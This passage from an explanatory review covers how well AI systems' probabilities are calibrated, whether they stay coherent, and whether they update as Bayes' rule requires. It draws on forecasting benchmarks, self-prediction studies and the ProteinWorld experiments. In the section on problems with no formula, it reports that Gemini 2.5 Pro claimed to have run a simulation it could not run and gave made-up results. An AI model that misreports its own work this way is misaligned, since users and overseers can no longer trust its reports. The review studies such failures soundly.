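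On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident instead. They usually reported 25% confidence but picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time, perhaps because the choice of options hinted at the answer.

Some models refused to answer, mostly when a question asked for words from a copyrighted book. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of all questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have favored models that refuse the hardest questions.

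Some tests of factual knowledge report a guessing rate, which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right where it gave a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know." The rate matters to anyone who relies on the answers, but it doesn't measure calibration, because it ignores the model's confidence. Suppose two models each get 40 out of 100 questions right. The first answers every question. It gives 20 answers with 100% confidence, all of them right, and 80 with 25% confidence, 20 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100%. The second answers 50 questions with 99% confidence, gets 10 of them wrong, and says "I don't know" to the rest. Its guessing rate is only 17% (10 out of 60), but it is overconfident by 19 percentage points.

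A guessing rate also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a model should answer only when its credence is above 50%, but if there is no penalty, it should always answer. Two models with identical credences could have very different guessing rates because their developers trained them with different penalties.

### Forecasts of real events

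Private questions prevent memorisation only while they stay private. Questions about the future are safer because their answers don't exist yet. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, gives this as a reason for its FutureEval benchmark, in which developers enter automated forecasters, or bots. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored the bots on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

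Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable each year.

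Neither contest shows how well calibrated the bots are, because both rank forecasters on overall accuracy, and good resolution can make up for poor calibration. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published results, provides more direct evidence. It reports that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two quarterly tournaments. Platt scaling adjusts every forecast using one S-shaped curve, fitted to past results, that can pull extreme forecasts towards the middle or push cautious ones towards 0% or 100%. Like any relabelling of forecasts, it can't add resolution, so the improvement must come from calibration. For a gain of 0.016, the original forecasts must have missed the true frequencies by a root-mean-square average of at least about 13 percentage points.

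That is a large error for forecasters whose overall scores are now close to those of professionals, though the bots of summer 2026 may have a smaller one. At least one system, the AIA Forecaster, already uses Platt scaling as its final step. In an autumn 2025 survey of bot developers, capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum was the practice that best distinguished the more successful prize winners. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that extreme forecasts lowered the others' scores.

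Some of the calibration on ForecastBench may also reflect market prices rather than the forecasters' own judgement. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the current market price. A bot that repeated this price would be exactly as well calibrated as the market. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none was demonstrably better.

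### Predicting its own success

Models do much worse when they forecast their own success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on practical computing jobs, such as repairing software or configuring a server. The models read a description of each job and, before taking any action, gave a probability that they would complete it. They then attempted each job 32 times. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder jobs, but by less than their success rates fell.

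The gap was even larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of settling them. All were to be in geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to curved shapes. The model gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026, then worked on them until 1 September with web search, computation and separate copies of itself as reviewers.

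The researchers excluded 13 of the problems. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, three turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions, and the model had settled two only by exploiting a condition missing from the wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and a computer checked its proofs in the formal language Lean. Its average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions.

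| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 by always forecasting 10%. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. On the one problem that it rated at 90%, it reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities and then couldn't prove them.

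The order of the probabilities was more useful than their values. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.71), compared with 50% by chance. The 17 problems rated at 75% or higher produced four solutions, and the other 70 produced five, so a mathematician working on the top group would have found solutions about three times as often as one working on the rest. But this rests on only nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely related problems.

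The evidence of overconfidence is much firmer. The model chose its own problems, and picking the highest of many rough estimates tends to pick overestimates. That may well explain how the error arose, but it is still a calibration error. If a forecaster's 60% claims come true 60% of the time, they still do so after someone throws away every claim below 50%. The experiment also had no fixed budget, and more work might have produced more solutions, but the model would have needed another 45 to match its own forecast.

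### Whose ability does the confidence describe?

A model could be overconfident because its estimate reflects how hard a task looks but not the model's own weaknesses. One task in the study by Suvarna and colleagues fits this explanation. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, though, GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18%, and both were roughly right.

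In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) looked for the same pattern across 20 models and six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model yes-or-no questions about its ability, such as whether it could answer a question without seeing the paragraph that contained the answer, and compared the models in pairs. Suppose Claude says it can answer a question and Gemini says it can't. If each is reporting on its own ability, Claude should do better on questions like this one, and Gemini should do better on those where only Gemini says it can answer.

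The relationship was very weak. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the average pair scored 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small effects disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. Differences in accuracy can produce such effects because a strong model that usually says yes will tend to beat a weak one that usually says no, even if neither can tell which questions it will get right.

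On one mathematics benchmark the effect was larger (0.072) and remained when the models compared had similar accuracy. It came almost entirely from pairs of models in which only one was a reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they are interested in what a model can tell about its abilities without using them. The information is still useful to a user, but getting it takes about as much computation as solving the problem.

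Other models' opinions often predicted a model's success better than its own did. The study asked GPT-4o 20 times whether it could solve each mathematics problem, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. This predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.630, while the average of all the models' single yes-or-no answers reached 0.742. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the figures were 0.622 and 0.750. Some of this advantage probably comes from averaging many opinions, and the models in this part of the study were fairly old.

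The yes-or-no format is a more serious limitation, since a model will say yes whether it is 55% or 95% confident. The format would hide any knowledge of its own strengths that a model expressed only in the exact percentage. Models also tend to fail on the same questions, so each has fewer distinctive strengths and weaknesses to know about. But the models' shared sense of difficulty wasn't very accurate either. On general knowledge, its correlation with actual difficulty fell from 0.59 to 0.23 once Moran and Whiting removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed. So when two equally capable models give different answers, there is little reason to choose the more confident one, at least if neither has worked through the problem first.

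### What moves calibration

More reasoning helps up to a point. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. Its accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, so most of the improvement from low to standard came from better confidence ratings. However, the scores also varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Newer models did not always beat older ones, and the worst of the 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's most recent.

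It also matters whether a model states its confidence before or after it reasons. Finlay and colleagues trained one version of a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only at the start, and it learned to give nearly the same number every time. Its ECE on mathematics problems was an excellent 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Versions that rated their answers afterwards had AUROCs of about 0.8.

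Training has a larger effect than either. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding only correct answers. As Moran and Whiting point out, an admission of uncertainty then earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess is always worth making. In experiments by Finlay and colleagues, this kind of training raised the larger model's accuracy from 75% to 83%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.137 to 0.162. Its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528, meaning that its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were correct.

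Adding a reward based on the Brier score reversed the damage. With rewards for confidence both before and after reasoning, the larger model reached an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797, and its accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone. The improvement carried over only partly to subjects outside the training data. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.400 under the correctness reward. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts where the model was right only 5% of the time, ECE was 0.399, much better than the 0.942 under the correctness reward, but the model was still very overconfident.

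Training on human preferences can also harm calibration. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model became less calibrated after this training, and later studies found that such training can further inflate the confidence models state.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one, changed nothing else, and asked for the rating again. In some cases the model rated the correct answer much lower than its own wrong one. By comparing the model's internal activations in the two versions of these cases, the researchers could trace which components were pushing the rating up.

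Zhao and colleagues found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that push models towards high confidence ratings. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated about three quarters of the models' internal preference for high ratings over low ones. Within each model, mostly the same components appeared whether the questions came from trivia, web searches or academic subjects. Their response to the model's answer depended little on whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these models have a general bias towards high ratings, separate from the mechanism that retrieves facts.

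The researchers then weakened the signal in the ten most important components while the models rated their answers. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.020. The gains were smaller on academic questions, and nobody has yet shown that frontier models have a similar circuit. On the trivia questions, a slightly weaker intervention gave Llama an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. The stronger one gave Llama its best ECE, 0.020, but raised its Brier score to 0.161, so the model had become better calibrated on average but worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

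## Do an AI system's probabilities obey the laws of probability?

An AI system's probabilities obey the laws of probability only approximately. The best recent models come close on simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. Contradictions appear when the questions have more complex logical connections or are asked in separate conversations. A calibration score can miss these contradictions because it compares each answer with the outcome, not with the system's other answers.

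### The Dutch book argument

Suppose Ann and Ben play a match that one of them must win, and a system gives Ann a probability of 0.6 and Ben 0.5. As in the coin example, a bettor can sell the system a $1 ticket on each outcome at prices equal to its credences, 60 cents and 50 cents. The two tickets together pay $1, so the system loses 10 cents whoever wins. The system can also be made to lose if its credences sum to less than 1. At 0.5 and 0.4, a bettor could buy both tickets from the system for 90 cents and collect $1, and the system would again lose 10 cents.

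The general result goes back to Bruno de Finetti. If no single probability function could produce a set of credences, some combination of bets priced at those credences guarantees a loss. The converse also holds, and *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that it follows easily from expected values. If the credences come from one probability function, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero under that function, and so does any combination of them. A combination that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so there can't be one.

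That result is mathematical, but calling the agent irrational requires further assumptions. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out two. The first is that an agent with credence p in a statement should pay p dollars for a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The second is that the agent should pay as much for two bets together as the sum of what it would pay for each. An agent that dislikes risk may reject the first assumption. One that has just bought the ticket on Ann may reject the second and refuse to pay 50 cents for the ticket on Ben, because the two tickets together are plainly worth only a dollar.

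According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument began as a passing remark by Frank Ramsey, and philosophers still dispute what he meant it to show. On one common reading, the lost money matters only as a sign of inconsistency. The two tickets together are equivalent to a dollar, so an agent that values them at $1.10 has put two different values on the same thing. This reading suits language models better, since most of them never bet.

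Andrews and Sarkar turn the guaranteed loss into a score by fixing the total face value of the tickets at $1. With a 50-cent ticket on each player, the system pays 55 cents and gets back 50, so its incoherence is 0.05. This score always equals the smallest adjustment that would make the credences coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one credence. Here, lowering each credence by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.45.

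### Four tests

Researchers also test particular laws one at a time.

| Test | What coherence requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Credences in rival answers, exactly one of which is right, sum to 1 | 0.9 for Paris and 0.8 for Lyon |
| Conjunction | Credence in "A and B" equals credence in A × credence in B given A | 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B given A, but 0.6 for both |
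| Monotonicity | If A guarantees B, then B gets at least as high a credence as A | 0.3 for snow tomorrow, but 0.2 for snow this week |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same credence | 0.7 in one wording and 0.5 in the other |

Matta, Naphade and Zou apply all four in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Their main experiments use Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and they repeat a smaller version on nine other models. They test normalisation and calibration on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, and take paraphrases from the ParaRel collection. They test conjunction and monotonicity on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who is married to the director of this film?"

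They compared all three common methods of eliciting probabilities. For repeated sampling, the model answered each question 16 times, and a language model grouped the answers that meant the same thing.

| | Stated confidence | Token probability | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation: average distance of the sum from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 (automatic) |
| Conjunction: average error | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
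| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The normalisation errors are so large because the model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%. If it gives six different answers over 16 attempts and rates each at 100%, its credences sum to 6.

The same habit makes stated confidence look excellent on the other tests. A model that always reports 100% passes the conjunction test because 1 = 1 × 1, and it passes the monotonicity and paraphrase tests because its confidence never changes. The methods that report confidence near 100% violated monotonicity on as few as 4.9% of questions, while repeated sampling, which uses the whole scale, violated it on 31%.

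### What does the 31% refute?

Matta and colleagues point out that, in principle, a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the method doesn't measure them faithfully, or both. Repeated sampling is faithful only if the share of samples that give an answer equals the model's credence in it, and a perfectly coherent model might not generate text that way.

They suggest separating the two with the paraphrase test. If a method gives the same credence for every wording and the credences are still incoherent, the fault probably lies in the beliefs. But repeated sampling did poorly on that test. Its credences differed by 0.163 on average between two wordings of the same question. So by their own criterion, the 31% doesn't establish that the beliefs are incoherent, although they go on to describe the violations as failures of the model itself.

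The monotonicity test also has a problem. The experimenters first measure the model's confidence in its answer to the full question. They then supply the correct answer to the first step, ask only for the second, and count a violation if confidence falls. They reason that the second step alone must be easier than both steps together.

A coherent agent can fail this test. Suppose Gray directed the film, but the agent gives a credence of 0.9 to Hill and 0.1 to Gray. It is 95% sure that Hill is married to Wanda, so it answers "Wanda" to the full question with a credence of 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The experimenter then tells it that Gray was the director. The agent knows little about Gray, so it gives its best guess, Zoe, a credence of 0.3. Its confidence has fallen by more than half because it learned that its first step was wrong, and this breaks no law of probability.

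The claim that one answer guarantees the other is wrong. The correct answer to the full question depends on the correct answer to each step, but the test measures confidence in whatever answer the model prefers, and "Wanda" could be right only if the director was Hill. The conjunction test has the same defect. It would record a large error because it would compare the agent's 0.86 with 0.03, the product of its credence in the true director (0.1) and its credence in Zoe (0.3).

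Confidence in the final answer can even fall when the agent learns that its first step was right. Suppose the question is where the director was born, and the agent gives probability 0.6 to the director being Gray and 0.4 to Hill. It is 70% sure that Gray was born in France and 99% sure that Hill was. Its credence that the director was born in France is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.99, or about 0.82, and should fall to 0.70 when it learns that the director was Gray.

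Chance also produces apparent violations. If a model would give its favourite answer 80% of the time to both versions of a question, and each version were sampled 16 times, that answer would appear more often for the full question about 41% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations are not noise because the differences between paraphrases grew as they took more samples, but this doesn't settle whether the monotonicity violations are noise.

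Some of the violations may well be real, but the published 31% rate doesn't separate them from wrong first steps and sampling noise, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model's beliefs are incoherent. The test would be sound if it compared the model's credence in "the director is Gray, who is married to Zoe" with its credence in "Zoe" given that the director is Gray. For a coherent agent, the second can never be lower than the first.

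### A model built to give probabilities

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment on Jev, a commercial "typed-decision" model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. Businesses can use such a model to decide, for example, whether to flag a claim or pass it to a person, so contradictory probabilities could lead directly to contradictory actions.

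Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with its reasoning mode off. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 items, the model had to judge whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or left it open. In the other 60, it had to judge whether passages from medical research supported a yes answer, a no answer or neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied.

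| 480 pairs of a statement and its negation | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Above 50% for both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Below 50% for both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent, and not because it gave extreme answers. On the pairs where Jev and Qwen's token probabilities gave the original statement a similar probability, Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. But Jev still contradicted itself more than random variation would explain. The slight differences between its answers to a repeated question would account for an error of only about 0.013. When the researchers asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

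This result also reveals a calibration error without requiring the right answers. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so the average probability across the three questions should be one third. Jev's average was 0.38, so on average it assigned too much probability to statements that name a single label. The probabilities in its multiple-choice answers always sum to 1, so a calibration report based only on those answers would not have shown this error.

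The two columns for Qwen support Matta and colleagues' point about measurement. The model tended to reject both a statement and its negation when measured by token probabilities, but to accept both when measured by stated probabilities. The weights and the wording of the questions were the same, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how the probabilities were elicited.

The study includes a monotonicity test that a coherent agent would always pass. Only one label can apply, so "the label is neutral" can't be more probable than "the label is not contradiction". The models receive no new information between the questions. Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's token probabilities did so in 14.5%. These results are better evidence of incoherent answers than the 31%, though they come from a small study of one typed-decision model and one language model that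 wasn't allowed to reason. Li and colleagues cite other research in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to almost exactly 1.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

Zhu and Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models' probability judgments were incoherent, breaking basic identities in ways that resembled human errors. Since then, researchers have asked whether coherence could be used to measure forecasting skill long before anyone knows the outcomes.

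Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles and generated logically related versions. The checks included the four tests in the table and several more complicated identities. A forecaster failed a check if its contradiction was at least as bad as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. By this standard, o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks.

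Forecasters with fewer contradictions generally had better Brier scores. The correlation between total inconsistency and Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The most useful check was whether the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, equalled the probability of both P and Q. Its correlation with the Brier score reached 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on the news questions. This may be because a forecaster can pass it by answering 50% every time, without knowing anything.

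Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship in 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping ranges for the next day's return, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have been trained on the actual returns, which would affect their Brier scores.

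Neither study shows that coherence causes accuracy, because a good model is likely to be both more coherent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's forecasts to remove particular contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. *Latent Coherence* had a similar result. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. Coherence is therefore a reasonable way to compare forecasters that have not been trained for it, but it would be a poor training target on its own, because a model could become coherent by giving uninformative answers.

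Irrelevant details can also make a model's probabilities contradict each other. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note to GPT-OSS-120B's questions saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%, incoherence rose significantly. It rose most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or offered an uninformed guess of 70%. Some irrelevant notes increased it about tenfold. Even if optimism is weak evidence that the stock will rise, the model should have adjusted all of its probabilities consistently.

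### Can a next-word predictor be coherent?

Better training might remove these contradictions, but Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that they follow from how language models work.

The argument starts from the fact that a language model writes either the most probable next token or one drawn at random from its probability distribution. Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities would respect meaning. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" after "Is A not true?" Learning to predict text accurately should bring models closer to this ideal, because people who accept A usually also accept "A or B".

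When the model is asked how likely A is, the possible next words are themselves probabilities, such as "30%" and "10%", and the model may spread its token probabilities across several of them. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model's token probabilities reflect three coherent views of how likely each is.

| View | Token probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
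| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always writes the most probable answer, it follows the first view and gives 30% for A and 40% for B. But the other two views both put "A or B" at 30%, and together they outweigh the first, so the model gives 30% for "A or B" too. With $100 tickets, it would buy A for $30, buy B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it always loses $40. If the model's answers are drawn at random instead, it can contradict itself even on a single question. Goldstein constructs a similar case for preferences, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

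A person who was unsure between the three views would take their weighted average, which is coherent. Goldstein claims that a next-word predictor can't do this, because choosing the most likely thing to write differs from estimating how likely an event is. More computing power wouldn't help, since a good predictor of text will always be uncertain about the next word.

The last step of Goldstein's argument is the weakest. Goldstein acknowledges that the example requires every view to have a token probability below one half. If a single view had more than that, it would win every time and the answers would be coherent. Goldstein replies that training penalises extreme predictions, but it doesn't penalise certainty where the text leaves only one sensible continuation. A reasoning model can write out the three views, multiply each by its weight, add the results, and then be almost certain that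 the next number is 21%.

The stock experiment suggests that this kind of certainty is common. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same number all five times for 95% of the questions, and averaging its answers reduced incoherence only slightly. If the contradictions had come from random draws among several views, averaging should have removed most of them. The model seems to give a definite answer to each question, but the answers aren't fully consistent with each other. This is a different fault from the one Goldstein derives from next-word prediction.

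Researchers can also look for coherence in a model's internal quantities, not just in its written answers. In Goldstein's example, an experimenter who read the token probabilities and took the average would recover 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein objects that such quantities are not beliefs unless they guide coherent action, but there could still be a coherent set of probabilities to measure.

Goldstein concedes more to the reply that a model can be coherent within a single conversation. Once its answers for A and B are part of the text, a capable model can add them to get its answer for "A or B". When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one query, the model's incoherence fell to roughly what rounding would produce. Jev, however, had the same negation error, 0.064, whether it received the ten questions about an item together or separately.

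The improvement may come mostly from the model adjusting its numbers to satisfy an obvious constraint. Consistent with this, asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence in the stock experiment, while pairing events with a looser logical connection increased it. Asking for related probabilities together is still useful, but it doesn't ensure that different conversations will agree. A model could give Ann 0.6 and Ben 0.4 in one conversation, and give each of them 0.5 in another. Each pair is coherent, but a bettor who sold the model a ticket on Ann in the first conversation and a ticket on Ben in the second would still make 10 cents.

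## Do AI systems update correctly when the right answer can be computed?

The best models update correctly when the experimenter supplies the whole problem and lets them reason before answering. Without reasoning, the same models often get the posterior badly wrong. Even strong models become less reliable when they have to supply part of the problem themselves, such as how far to trust a witness.

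### The reference posterior

To test updating directly, an experimenter invents a problem small enough to solve and tells the system the prior and the likelihoods. The answer from Bayes' rule is called the reference posterior. For the coin that landed heads three times, the reference posterior is 0.80 that the coin is biased and 0.20 that it is fair.

With only two possibilities, the plain difference between the two answers is a good enough measure of error. With more, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the reference posterior and q is the system's answer,

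KL(p ‖ q) = sum over the hypotheses of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The divergence is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. For a system that answers 0.95 for biased and 0.05 for fair, it is

0.80 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.95) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05) = −0.137 + 0.277 = 0.14

Swapping p and q gives 0.09. The direction matters much more when an answer contains a zero. If the system assigns probability 1 to the coin being biased, KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because the second term divides 0.20 by 0. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is ln(1 ÷ 0.80) = 0.22. So KL(p ‖ q) penalizes a system for ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible, and KL(q ‖ p) penalizes it for keeping one that the evidence has excluded.

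In their study of language models, Filbry and colleagues use KL(p ‖ q), because wrongly discarding a hypothesis is usually the worse mistake in science. Conditionalisation only multiplies credences, so a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the later evidence. To avoid infinite scores, they raise every credence below one in a million to that level. The system that was certain of a biased coin would then score about 2.3.

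### Invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of fictional worlds with made-up names and random numbers, to test whether models can update like a scientist without drawing on the science they learned in training. Each of the five worlds has eight classes of protein, eight hidden attributes and six possible experiments. The model receives the prior, the distribution of every attribute in every class, and an exact description of how each experiment works. After each result, it gives a probability for every class. Each class in each world was the right answer in one run, for a total of 40 runs.

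In the simple version, each attribute follows a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the class, and each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. The likelihood of a class is the height of its curve at the measured value.

Filbry and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller world of four equally likely classes. An unknown protein has a measured "Helix-Torsion Index" of −1.47. At that value, the curve for Xylocorein, centred at −0.78, has a height of 0.354, and the curve for Nebulase, centred at 0.94, has a height of 0.012. The other two heights are almost zero, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967.

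Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357 when it had to answer immediately. It favored the right class but gave the other far too much probability. With reasoning switched on, it gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033.

### Passive and active oracles

Filbry and colleagues compared each model with two ideal reasoners, which they call oracles. The passive oracle computes the posterior from the same experiments and results the model had, so any difference between the model and this oracle is an error in the model's updating.

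The active oracle starts from the same prior as the model but runs its own investigation. For each of them, the next experiment is the one expected to reduce uncertainty most given its own current beliefs, so a model with bad beliefs may also get less useful experiments. The gap between their final credences in the true class measures the total effect of the model's bad beliefs, including any effect through the experiments. The gap is only meaningful as an average, because a model that jumps to a conclusion after one experiment will sometimes be lucky and beat the oracle.

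Without reasoning, all five open models (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen-3.6-35B) did badly. Their answers diverged sharply from the passive oracle's after a few experiments, and they finished at least 30 percentage points behind the active oracle. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. The weaker models did no better than random guessing.

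When the three newer models reasoned before answering, their KL divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they saw, and Gemma-4-31B matched the active oracle throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where a model reached its reasoning token limit before the last step. The models also often spent thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer.

None of these was a leading model when the study appeared in October 2026, so the failures without reasoning may not apply to stronger models.

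### When there is no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on each other, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. Finding a likelihood means averaging over all possible values of the hidden attributes, and no closed formula gives that average. Even the oracle has to estimate it, by generating 30,000 random proteins of each class and averaging the probability that each would produce the observed result.

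Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), with and without the ability to run Python code. The table shows its answers after two experiments in a world with four classes. The last row shows the KL divergence calculated from these rounded figures, using the one-in-a-million floor.

| Class | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
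|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL(oracle ‖ model) | | 1.07 | 4.89 | below 0.01 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini correctly worked out that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described doing so and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from typical attribute values and ruled out two classes with a combined 42% chance of being right. With Python available, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per class. Over all the runs, it matched the active oracle.

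Inventing a simulation isn't a universal fault. Gemma-4-31B recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to a rough approximation.

Which of the two failures in the table counts as worse depends on the direction of the KL divergence. In the direction used in the table, ruling out two classes is by far the worse mistake. In the reverse direction, the made-up simulation is worse, at 0.79 against 0.56. The 4.89 also depends heavily on the floor, and would be about 2 with a floor of one in a thousand. Because a few zeros can dominate an average KL divergence, the gap from the active oracle is a useful second measure.

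### Twenty questions

Filbry and colleagues also had the models play twenty questions with 40 animals. Nobody can write down the correct prior over all animals, so they built the reference from each model's own probabilities for single answers. This tests the model's consistency rather than its accuracy. Under strict Bayesian updating, a model that left the platypus off its original list would give it a prior of zero and could never guess it, so the game departed from that rule and let models add new animals as they played.

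The results resembled those for the proteins. Without reasoning, every model scored at least 30 points below the active oracle, and the weakest almost never found the animal. Reasoning helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

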